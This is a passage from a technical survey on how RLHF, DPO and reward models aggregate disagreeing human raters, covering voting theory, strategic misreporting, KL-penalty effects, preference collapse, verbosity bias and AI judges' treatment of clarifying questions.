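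The most serious limit on any method that learns only from comparisons is that populations with opposite average preferences can produce the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine two populations choosing between answers A and B, where everyone values A at 0. In the first population, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so their labels are identical. Any algorithm that gives one fixed ranking for those labels must therefore misrank the answers by average value for at least one population.

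The same problem arises in the reset question. Suppose the purposive raters thought L was a decent answer and gave it 6 instead of 0. L would then average 7.6, and P would still average 6. Every comparison would stay the same, so majority voting and pairwise fitting would still put P first. If replies to some customers stop after the first full stop, a list could be useless to them, while a single sentence would be a mild inconvenience to everyone else. We cannot tell from the labels whether this is so.

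Halpern and colleagues report bounds on how much value such a rule can lose. They describe a model, analyzed by Gölz and colleagues, in which each rater values answers between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula. A sharpness parameter η sets how reliably raters pick the answer they value more. When η is large, the worst-case ratio between the average value of the best available answer and that of the Borda winner is at least about η, and it grows no faster than η². No rule that sees one comparison per rater can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, so much of the loss comes from the data and would remain under any rule. Halpern and colleagues also cite work showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the mix of opinions, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences.

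Average utility is not always a better target than the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a method that gives full weight to extreme preferences may cater to a small group with dangerous ones. The Borda count ignores how strongly raters feel, which protects against raters who score everything 0 or 10 but also ignores cases where the stakes really are higher for a minority.

### Does the Borda theorem describe real reward models?

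In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well even though it breaks many rules that voting theorists consider basic. One such rule is that the Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others, should come first. Pairwise fitting breaks this rule in the example with M2, where P is the Condorcet winner. They attribute RLHF's success to the fact that, in practice, usually only one person labels each pair, so every recorded share is 0 or 1. They prove that a fit to such data gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one.

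For pairs with several labels, they recommend taking a majority vote before fitting. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. With L, M, P and M2, P wins three contests, M two, M2 one and L none, so adding M2 no longer helps the blend. Halpern and colleagues agree that voting first has this effect, and note that many prominent projects process their labels this way.

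The argument about single labels helps little when raters read the instruction differently, because with one label per pair, the majority is just whoever happened to label it. Suppose we draw a random rater from the 60–40 pool for each of the three pairs among L, M and P. P wins both of its comparisons only 36 percent of the time, M wins both of its own 24 percent of the time, and L 16 percent. In the remaining 24 percent, the labels form a cycle, such as P over M, M over L and L over P. Xiao and colleagues prove that the reward model will respect the recorded preferences, but those often differ from the preferences of the pool.

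A cycle can also exist among the raters themselves. The two groups in the example cannot produce one, because the larger group's ranking wins every vote, but three groups of equal size can. Suppose the first group ranks the answers L, M, P. The second puts completeness ahead of the length limit and ranks them M, P, L. The third likes the list best and would rather read an incomplete sentence than an unreadable one, so it ranks them P, L, M. Two thirds of the raters then prefer L to M, two thirds prefer M to P, and two thirds prefer P to L. Every answer has an overall win rate of one half, so the fit gives all three the same score. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that with only three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that always choosing the answer with the highest Borda score, as training without regularization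 does, cannot represent such a lack of consensus.

Another objection is that real reward models do not score each answer independently, because they use the same parameters for all answers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda result depends on reward functions that can give any answer any score, and that a linear reward model, which adds up weighted features of an answer, cannot implement the Borda count. Such a model can reverse a unanimous preference.

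Suppose a crude reward model can only multiply an answer's word count by a learned weight. L has 12 words, P has 34, M has 39 and, say, M2 has 45. Sixty percent of raters prefer each of the longer answers to L, and because L is so much shorter, these comparisons push the weight up strongly. All raters prefer M to M2, which pushes the weight down, but more weakly because the two differ by only six words. The weight ends up positive, so the model scores M2 above M although every rater prefers M. Reward models built on language models use far richer features, but they too must fit all comparisons at once. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry penalty can restore agreement with unanimous and majority preferences.

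Dai and Fleisig, in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), examine where the analogy with voting fails. An election has a short list of candidates, while an assistant can produce a practically endless range of answers, which shifts during training. The Borda theorem therefore best describes where the training objective pushes a reward model when many raters label similar prompts, and a particular model may end up elsewhere. Developers can also change where the objective pushes by changing the penalty used in fitting. An, Nakshbandi and Du argue in *Differential Voting* (2026) that this penalty defines the voting rule, and that the usual Bradley–Terry penalty is one choice among several.

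### When a majority vote finds the right answer

There is a good argument for majority voting when the instruction's author had one definite intention. Suppose the business either would or would not accept a numbered list, and each of five raters independently guesses correctly 60 percent of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

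If raters are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of five is correct 68 percent of the time, and a vote of twenty-five about 85 percent. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires only that each rater is right more often than not and that their mistakes are independent.

Even here, the margin of the vote is worth keeping, because a majority label treats a three-to-two vote and a unanimous one alike. If the two intentions were equally likely beforehand, the winning side is 60 percent likely to be right after a three-to-two vote and 88 percent likely after a unanimous one.

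A vote can also identify the likelier intention without identifying the best answer. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the business meant its instruction purposively, and that the scores in the example measure how well each answer would serve the business. P scores 10 if the business meant it that way and 0 if it didn't, so its expected score is 6. M scores 7 either way. A developer who wanted the best expected result would choose M, even though the majority is probably right about the instruction.

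The jury argument fails when raters share a bias. Suppose each rater is right 80 percent of the time on two thirds of prompts. On the remaining third, some feature, such as extra length, misleads raters, and each is right only 20 percent of the time. A single rater is then right 60 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 65 percent. Adding raters cannot raise this above 67 percent, because a larger panel is more reliably wrong on the misleading prompts. Paying raters to match their colleagues would also make their mistakes less independent.

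The argument also fails when authors mean different things by the same instruction. If 60 percent of the businesses that write "Answer in one sentence" would accept the list and 40 percent would not, there is no single fact for the raters to guess. A large enough panel will choose P nearly every time. An assistant that learns to give P will then serve 60 percent of the businesses, however many raters are added.

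Taking the majority label from even a small panel makes the majority look larger than it is. Suppose five raters, drawn from a large pool that is 60 percent purposive, label each of many prompts like the reset question. By the same calculation as before, P becomes the majority label on about 68 percent of the prompts. A reward model that treats these prompts alike will learn a gap of about 0.77 between P and L. With one rater per prompt, the gap would be 0.41, matching the true split, and with twenty-five it would be about 1.7. The extra evidence would justify the wider gap if the raters were all guessing at one intention, but when prompt authors' intentions differ, the wider gap makes the model overconfident in P.

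### Raters who misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that pairwise fitting gives raters a reason to misstate their preferences, because voting theorists have long known that people can gain this way under the Borda count. In the original example with three answers, the four literal raters end up with P, which they score 0. If they pretend to like M best and report the ranking M, L, P, then M wins all of its comparisons with L and 40 percent of those with P, for 1.4 points, while P still has 1.2. The reward model then favors M, which the literal raters score 7.

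The purposive raters can respond by falsely reporting P, L, M. P then wins again, with 1.2 points to 1.0 for L and 0.8 for M. But in the recorded labels, 60 percent of raters now prefer L to M, when 60 percent actually prefer M to L. Anyone who later used those labels to study the disagreement would get the majority preference between L and M backwards.

Under averaging, the purposive raters can gain by misreporting their scores. M wins if everyone scores honestly, but if the purposive raters give M a 0, its average falls to 2.8 and P wins with 6. Under majority voting, no one in this example can gain by misreporting, because six of the ten raters put P first and the other four cannot outvote them. With three or more groups and no majority, raters may be able to gain by misreporting under voting as well.

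*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters can steer results both by how they label and by which comparisons they supply. The example with M2 shows why choosing comparisons might influence the outcome. A literal group that could submit its own answers would benefit from submitting weak versions of L.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof. A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. With one of the two methods, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that no rater cares about.

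Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, give raters only 1/k of the average benefit they would get from the best available policy. For the ten raters of the reset question, this means no strategyproof method can guarantee more than a tenth of the achievable benefit, though many sets of raters would lose much less. The proof builds on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

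The proposed compromise learns a separate set of preference weights for each rater, takes the median of each weight, and then chooses a policy cautiously to allow for error in the estimates. A rater who exaggerates usually cannot move a median far. With enough data and some further assumptions, the method leaves raters only a small incentive to lie and approaches the best policy. If the ten raters differed only in how much weight they gave to the exact wording, the median would fall among the six purposive raters, and it would stay the same however strongly the literal raters held their views.

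Another option is random dictatorship, the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). The rule picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Raters do best by reporting honestly, because a rater's report matters only if that rater is picked, and then it decides the outcome. On the reset question, the rule would choose P six times in ten and L the other four, but never M, the only answer that both groups scored above 6.

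How much this matters depends on whether raters care about the final assistant. A contractor paid per label may never use it, and gains little by lying about L and M. Customers who rate a product they rely on have more reason to lie, as do organized groups that want an assistant to favor their own interpretation of a rule.

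## When optimization produces a blend, a hedge or a commitment

Averaging raters' scores does not by itself produce a blend of the answers, because training makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers. In the scored example, P, the numbered list, averages 6 and L, the incomplete sentence, averages 4, so a blend emerges only if some blend averages above 6.

### When each kind of answer wins

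Suppose both groups of raters give M, the overlong sentence with all the steps, the same score, m. P averages ten times the purposive share and L ten times the literal share, so M has the highest average only if m is more than ten times the larger share, or 6 in this case. M would win with a score of 7, but P would win if raters found M so hard to follow that they gave it 3. The threshold rises as the split becomes more lopsided, from 5 when the raters divide evenly to 9 when they divide 90 to 10.

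The same test applies to the other possible responses. Their scores below are invented, like the others.

| Response to the reset question | Literal raters (4) | Purposive raters (6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to L | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Commit to P | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Blend, if M is readable | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Blend, if M is unreadable | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hedge with a vague sentence about the manual | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |
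| Enumerate, giving both L and P | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Clarify by asking the customer | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The hedge does badly because it helps nobody, but it can win when a wrong answer is much worse than a useless one. Suppose each group rated the other group's favorite −10, perhaps because a wrong format breaks the business's message system. P would then average 2 and L −2, and a vague sentence that everyone rated 3 would beat both. If the same ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 10, the vague sentence would still win, with 6.5 to P's 6.

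Enumerating cannot beat P here, because it breaks the length limit just as P does and adds text that purposive raters don't want. Enumerating does better when the extra text barely lowers ratings. If someone asks when Malaysia became independent, an answer that gives 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for Malaysia might score 9 with every rater. That answer would then beat either date alone unless more than 90 percent of raters had the same date in mind.

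A clarifying question scores poorly if raters judge only that one reply. If they judge the whole conversation, and the person answering it knows what the instruction meant, both groups give the final answer 10, minus a penalty for the delay. Asking then scores higher than P if the penalty is less than 4 points. In the reset example, however, a customer who asks for all five steps gets P, which literal raters still score 0, so asking first only adds a delay.

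These thresholds apply to averaged scores. Under pairwise fitting, the result also depends on which other answers raters see.

### How a mild majority becomes near-certain behavior

Small differences in reward can produce large differences in behavior. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of an answer that 51 percent of raters prefer. An accurate reward model scores it slightly above the alternative, and an assistant that only maximizes reward gives it every time.

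Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, partly to stop the assistant from exploiting flaws in the reward model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the assistant gives. Training therefore tries to maximize

average reward − β × average log(new probability / old probability)

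At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the assistant can give only L or P and is equally likely to give either before training, and that 60 percent of raters prefer P. The fitted score for P is then higher than the score for L by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, so after training the odds of P over L are e^(0.405/β). At β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the assistant gives P 60 percent of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1 and it gives P about 98 percent of the time.

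| Raters who prefer P | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, the formula predicts commitment to the majority's answer in most cases.

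The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If a reward model's scores were all ten times larger, β = 1 would have the effect that β = 0.1 has in the table. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) makes a related point about direct preference optimization, where β combines the strength of the penalty with an assumption about how noisy raters' choices are.

Almost always giving the majority's preferred answer may still serve more people than matching the raters' proportions. An assistant that always gives P satisfies the 60 percent of businesses that want it, while one that gives P at random 60 percent of the time gives the right answer in only 52 percent of conversations (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

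Slocum and colleagues favor more proportional output, mainly because it represents a range of opinions and because a user can sample several attempts at a hard problem. Neither reason applies well to a customer who gets one reply about a reset. They acknowledge that favoring the majority can help when raters disagree through random error, since it then works like a majority vote.

### Direct preference optimization and one-sided labels

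Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same result without a separate reward model. For each labeled pair, the penalty, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) writes it out, is

−log σ(β × [log(new/old) for the chosen answer − log(new/old) for the rejected answer])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and new and old are the answer's probabilities after and before training. This is the Bradley–Terry penalty with the expression in parentheses in place of the score gap. With six labels for P and four for L, the penalty is smallest when that expression equals 0.405, which again gives odds of e^(0.405/β). Slocum and colleagues prove the equivalence for any two answers.

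With more than two answers, the result also depends on which pairs the data contain. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), DPO's optimum then generally has no simple formula. The example with L, M and P shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. If all three answers start out equally likely and every pair is equally common, the fitted scores at β = 0.1 lead the assistant to give P, the purposive answer, about 93 percent of the time. Adding M2, the wordier version of M that every rater ranks just below it, leads the assistant to give M, the blend, about 90 percent of the time instead.

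With majority labels, no finite gap minimizes the DPO loss, just as none minimizes a reward model's loss. In DPO the gap is computed from the assistant's own probabilities, so indefinite training would push L's probability toward zero at any β.

A penalty on large scores can limit the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. When the labels are unanimous, the gap that minimizes the penalized loss is about 2.1 at λ = 0.1 and about 3.9 at λ = 0.01. How strongly the assistant favors P therefore depends on the training setting λ rather than on the size of the majority.

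### Preference collapse and its correction

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme result preference collapse, in which training virtually erases a minority's preference. A small β can cause it, but they consider the starting model a more important cause. The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so any imbalance in them carries over. Suppose the starting model gives L 90 percent of the time and 60 percent of raters prefer P. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the trained assistant gives P only 14 percent of the time because much of the original imbalance remains. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), it gives P about 87 percent of the time, which overcomes the imbalance but exaggerates the raters' majority.

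Xiao and colleagues found such imbalances in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The starting model very often put nearly all the probability on one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread.

They suggest that length may be part of the explanation. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of the pieces of text that make it up. P is 22 words longer than L, so if each additional word halves the probability, P is about four million times less likely. But this compares two exact texts. An assistant can word a five-step list in thousands of ways, and their combined probability determines how often a customer receives a list. The measurements may therefore overstate how strongly a model favors one reading over the other.

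Their correction replaces the penalty for drift with a bonus for variety, so training maximizes the average of reward − log(new probability). The optimal probabilities are then proportional to e^(reward), which gives a 60/40 split between P and L whatever the starting model did. They prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, no other penalty of this general kind always makes the trained model match the reward model's preferences.

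Trying this directly produced unreadable text. In one example, the assistant repeated "thank" over and over. Most possible strings of text are meaningless, and without a pull toward the starting model, training doesn't rule them out. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model, was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B with the correction and about 7 with the standard penalty.

They therefore applied the variety bonus only to text that was reasonably likely under the starting model and kept the usual penalty for everything else. They then measured how far the assistant's relative preference between two answers was from the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B, this distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 in the setting they highlight. Across the three values of β they tried, the best version reduced it by 13 to 30 percent, so most of the mismatch remained.

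The correction also raised the average length of Llama-2-7B's answers in the highlighted setting from 108 to 254. On the reset question, a similar increase could favor P regardless of the share of raters who preferred it. The comparison used the reward model as its standard, so it doesn't show that the assistant matched human raters better.

Slocum and colleagues give variety its own weight, α, and keep β for staying close to the starting model. For two answers, the optimum is

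new probability ∝ (old probability)^(β/α) × (share of raters who prefer the answer)^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives the standard method. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, an assistant that starts by giving L 90 percent of the time would end up giving P about 55 percent of the time, fairly close to the raters' 60. In the paper's experiments, however, an α between β and 1 worked best, and quality fell at higher values.

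### Do trained models follow the formula?

The derivations above depend on assumptions that real training doesn't meet. Xiao and colleagues state two of them, that the assistant can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the exact optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) likewise ties the equivalence behind DPO to a tabular model, one that can set the probability of each answer to each prompt separately. Language models and reward models can't do this because they share parameters across prompts.

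Developers may also stop training early, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. And reward models are often overconfident. If one learned a gap of 0.81 for our 60/40 split, twice the correct value, β = 2 would restore the raters' proportions.

Experiments support the direction of the prediction more than its size. Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B, another small model, with different weights on variety. A higher weight produced more varied answers and lost less quality than the usual method of adding randomness to each word choice. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the model trained with standard DPO was more overconfident than the model it started from, and enough added weight on variety reversed this. These questions have correct answers, so the test doesn't measure whether an assistant would give L and P in the proportions that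 raters prefer them.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found a less regular pattern in two related lines of models, Think and Instruct. In the Instruct line, diversity collapsed during DPO, as the formula would suggest. In the Think line, it collapsed earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Reinforcement learning then increased the diversity of meaning on most tasks in the Think line, but in the Instruct line it removed 37 percent of the original diversity on a set of math problems.

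A reward for correct answers caused that reduction, not rater disagreement. The Think result matters more here, because an assistant may already favor one reading when preference training begins. But variety in wording or problem-solving isn't the same as variety in how a model interprets an instruction.

A closer test would vary how developers handle disagreement among raters and then measure the assistant's answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues) did this for toxicity.

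### A taste for length instead of a reading

An assistant that gives P may not have learned the purposive reading. P is longer than L and uses a list, so a reward model can fit the raters' choices by scoring long or formatted answers higher on every prompt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, in which longer answers look more helpful, as a common source of error in preference data.

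Such a preference can override what most raters want for a particular instruction. Suppose a quarter of the prompts set a length limit, and on those, 60 percent of raters prefer the short answer that obeys it. On the other prompts, 70 percent prefer the longer answer. A reward model that responds only to length will predict that longer answers win 62.5 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.7). At β = 0.1, if short and long answers start out equally likely, the assistant will give the longer one about 99 percent of the time, even on prompts with a limit, where most raters prefer the short one.

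*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar conflict with 60 artificial raters in three equal groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One reward model, trained on all their choices, matched the best-served group's choices 56 percent of the time and the other two groups' choices 40 and 41 percent. Its overall accuracy was 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing, so the errors may be due as much to the simple model as to the mixing of preferences. The study did not train an assistant on these rewards.

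Changing the reason behind an instruction, as in the summer-camp experiment, would help show whether a trained assistant has learned a purposive reading or only a preference for length. Suppose the business adds that its message system cuts replies off after the first full stop. An assistant that learned the purposive reading should switch from P to M, which fits all the steps into one sentence. An assistant that learned only to prefer lists would still give P.

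A blend can also arise without any preference for compromise. If some training data come from a program that counts sentences, and raters of other prompts reward complete answers, the assistant can satisfy both by packing everything into one sentence. It would then give M even if every rater of the reset question found M unreadable.

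## How reward models and AI judges score split examples

If raters split 60–40 over two answers, a reward model fit to their pairwise labels should score the answers only about 0.41 apart. This assumes the model can match the labels for each pair. In use, though, it scores pairs it has never seen, so it has to infer from the text alone whether people would disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can do this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets whose disagreements they had sorted by cause. They did not separate literal from purposive readings, so their results cover disagreement of every kind.

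### Reward models on unseen pairs

The researchers trained separate reward models for each dataset, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion parameters. They trained some on majority labels and others on every rater's label. Most were Bradley–Terry models. Because HelpSteer2 has scores instead of comparisons, they also trained models on it to predict those scores with a squared-error penalty. They tested each model on 500 held-out pairs. They also tested two larger public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), but only on MultiPref, because both had already been trained on parts of HelpSteer2.

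The first two columns of results below show how strongly each model favored the answer it scored higher. For Bradley–Terry models, this is the predicted chance that a rater would choose that answer. For the other models, it is the gap between the two scores. These gaps cannot be compared across models because their scales differ. "Agreed" pairs are those on which no rater rejected the majority's choice, and "tied" pairs are those most raters called a tie.

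| Reward model | Test data | Agreed pairs | Tied pairs | Detecting strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 67% | 58% | 0.438 |
| Skywork | MultiPref | 84% | 76% | 0.494 |
| Nemotron | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 | 0.400 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% | 0.489 |
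| Squared error, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.488 |
| Squared error, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.481 |

Zhang and colleagues found that the models scored diverging pairs about as decisively as agreed ones. For example, the squared-error model with majority labels scored the two answers in a diverging pair an average of 1.22 apart, closer to the 1.57 for agreed pairs than to the 0.86 for ties. When each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it, the gap was slightly wider, at 1.34, even though the sharper disagreement was more reason for doubt.

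The last column shows how well a small gap predicts strong disagreement among raters. It gives the area under a detection curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and all eight results are lower. For Nemotron, the pair with strong disagreement had the smaller gap only 40 percent of the time, so a large gap would have predicted disagreement better.

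Preference accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, would not reveal this problem. All eight models agreed with between 64 and 68 percent of individual raters' labels, and keeping every label changed that agreement by at most 1.5 percentage points. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because when four raters split three to one, no single choice can match more than 75 percent of their labels.

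### Why keeping every label lowers confidence everywhere

Training on all labels made the models less confident. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model's average preference on agreed pairs fell from 79 to 67 percent. But it also fell on ties, and the score gaps between responses were no more useful for identifying disputed pairs.

Suppose four raters label each training pair, agreeing on half the pairs and splitting three to one on the rest. A reward model trained on the majority labels learns to be nearly certain about every pair, because those labels don't record the splits. If the model is trained on all four labels and can tell the two kinds of pair apart, it learns to be nearly certain about the unanimous pairs and 75 percent confident about the split ones. If it can't tell them apart, its best prediction is 87.5 percent for every pair. It is then less confident than with majority labels,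 but the gaps between its scores for the two responses still don't show which pairs divided the raters.

Shrinking every gap by the same factor doesn't change the detection score, which depends only on the order of the pairs. The squared-error models roughly followed this pattern. Switching from majority labels to all labels shrank their average gap to 43 percent of its previous size on agreed pairs and to 40 percent on ties.

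Training does favor a model that can tell the two kinds apart. In the example, its average Bradley–Terry penalty is 0.28, compared with 0.38 for a model that can't. The text also contains some information that a model could use to separate them, since models in the same study that predicted a spread of scores reached 0.65 on the detection test for HelpSteer2.

Single scores probably do so badly because many disputes concern features that are easy to see. Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. A reward model that has learned to favor length scores a long answer far above a short one, even though people often disagree about such pairs.

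The reduced confidence may also have little effect on the trained assistant. With β = 0.1 and a 67 percent preference, an assistant that starts out equally likely to give either answer still ends up giving the higher-scoring one almost every time.

### AI judges on the same pairs

An AI judge is a language model that receives a prompt, one or more answers and grading instructions, and returns a verdict. Developers use judges to compare assistants and can also use the verdicts as training rewards. A judge can be allowed to declare a tie, unlike a reward model that only produces scores.

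Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the grading prompt from a benchmark called Arena-Hard and counted how often it named a winner.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when raters diverged as when they agreed. It named one much less often for ties, so it could recognize two answers of similar quality but treated disputed answers like unequal ones. The HelpSteer2 results are less clear. The judge named a winner on 57.3 percent of all diverging pairs, about 7 percentage points less than on agreed pairs, but there was no such difference on strongly diverging pairs.

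Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie wherever preferences are likely to diverge. That seems too strict for the pairs in which raters disagreed partly because a few of them missed an error in an answer or considered it minor. A judge that notices the error should name a winner. A tie makes more sense when raters disagree about what an instruction means, but it hides the disagreement, because the judge would also call a tie between two answers that everyone considers equal.

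### Enumerating and clarifying

The judge's verdict matters most when an assistant has a policy for unclear requests, such as listing the possible readings or asking for clarification. Zhang and colleagues compared these two policies on underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that an assistant should not simply fulfill as written. They collected answers from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and used GPT-4o to pick out those that listed readings or asked for clarification. A judge scored each answer individually. Answers that listed readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

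The judge scored the enumerating answers 1.54 points higher, but this gap doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. The models chose when to ask clarifying questions, so the two groups may have contained different prompts, and the comparison includes no human scores for the same answers. The sorting instructions may also have widened the gap, because they defined an enumerating answer as a "well-rounded statement that includes multiple perspectives," which sounds like a good answer, and put clarifying questions in a category called "Refusal."

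Each answer could also be placed in only one category, even though an assistant can give the most likely answer and then ask whether it was the right one. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of how models respond to 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions, records answering and asking separately, so one response can count as both. Scoring such responses would show whether judges penalize asking a question or failing to answer.

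The second comparison used WildBench, a benchmark in which a judge scores models' answers to real users' requests. Zhang and colleagues ranked its prompts by how much disagreement one of their reward models predicted, and read the top 50. Eight were underspecified. In six of those eight, one of the answering models asked for clarification, and its response lost in five.

Six cases are too few to estimate how often clarifying loses. An answer with an even chance against its rival would still lose at least five of six comparisons about 11 percent of the time, and the result is compatible with a true loss rate anywhere from about 36 percent to more than 99 percent. The loss rate also depends on the rival, because an average answer would usually lose to the best of four others. The evidence on refusals is much stronger. On 21 of the 50 prompts, one model complied and another refused, and the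 judge favored the complying answer every time.

In one of the underspecified prompts, the user asked for three possible Spanish translations of a suggestive, ambiguous English phrase. GPT-4 Turbo noted the ambiguity and gave three translations, and the judge gave it an 8. Gemini 1.5 asked what the phrase meant and got a 2. GPT-4 Turbo's response both followed the instruction and covered several readings, so we can't tell from the scores which of these the judge rewarded.

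### What this does to training

If developers use a judge's scores as rewards, the judge's preference for enumerating becomes a training incentive. Suppose an assistant starts out equally likely to enumerate or clarify, and its rewards are the average scores, 8.48 for enumerating and 6.94 for clarifying. After training, it would enumerate 82 percent of the time with β = 1 and about 96 percent with β = 0.5.

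These percentages depend on the judge and on β, but not on the people whose opinions the training is meant to reflect. They would be the same whether raters split evenly over an instruction or 90 to 10, and even if most raters would have preferred a clarifying question. Adding more human raters would not change this unless developers used their labels to correct the judge.

The judge in the CocoNot comparison also saw only one reply, which puts clarifying questions at the same disadvantage they face with human raters. It might have scored them higher if it had read the whole conversation, including the user's answer.

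Developers can also reward useful questions directly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses two rewards. The first gives a question more credit the more the user's reply increases a fixed reference model's probability of producing the known correct answer. The second rewards or penalizes the assistant at the end, depending on whether it asked or answered and whether the request had been labeled ambiguous.

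This requires a known correct answer and a label saying whether the request is ambiguous, but the raters disagree about both in the reset question. Someone who thinks "Answer in one sentence" plainly means one sentence would label the request clear.

### Newer reward models

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested date from 2024, and later research gives little reason to think that single-score models have since learned to recognize disputes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains some Bradley–Terry models on soft labels and others on majority labels, as baselines for models that also predict how uncertain a score is. It uses four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters, so it covers more data than the earlier experiment but no larger models.

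Other work still uses majority labels as the standard. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests its method for learning preference strength on MultiPref, using the majority vote of each pair's four raters as the correct label. On that test, a model that predicts 60 percent for a pair with a 60–40 split scores the same as one that predicts 99 percent, because both pick the same answer.

Some newer methods treat disagreement as a sign of poor work. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each annotator in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The average was 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2, where scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. The paper concludes that treating all annotators alike is suboptimal. That conclusion makes sense if the low scorers are careless. But if the score partly reflects agreement with other raters, a careful rater who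 reads instructions literally will look unreliable when most of the others read them for their purpose.

Suppose the literal and purposive readings conflict on a quarter of the items, and every rater matches the majority on 80 percent of the other items. On the conflicting items, purposive raters always match the majority and literal raters never do. Purposive raters would then match the majority 85 percent of the time overall, and literal raters 60 percent. Weighting raters by these agreement rates would widen the majority's lead.

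### Newer judges and panels of judges

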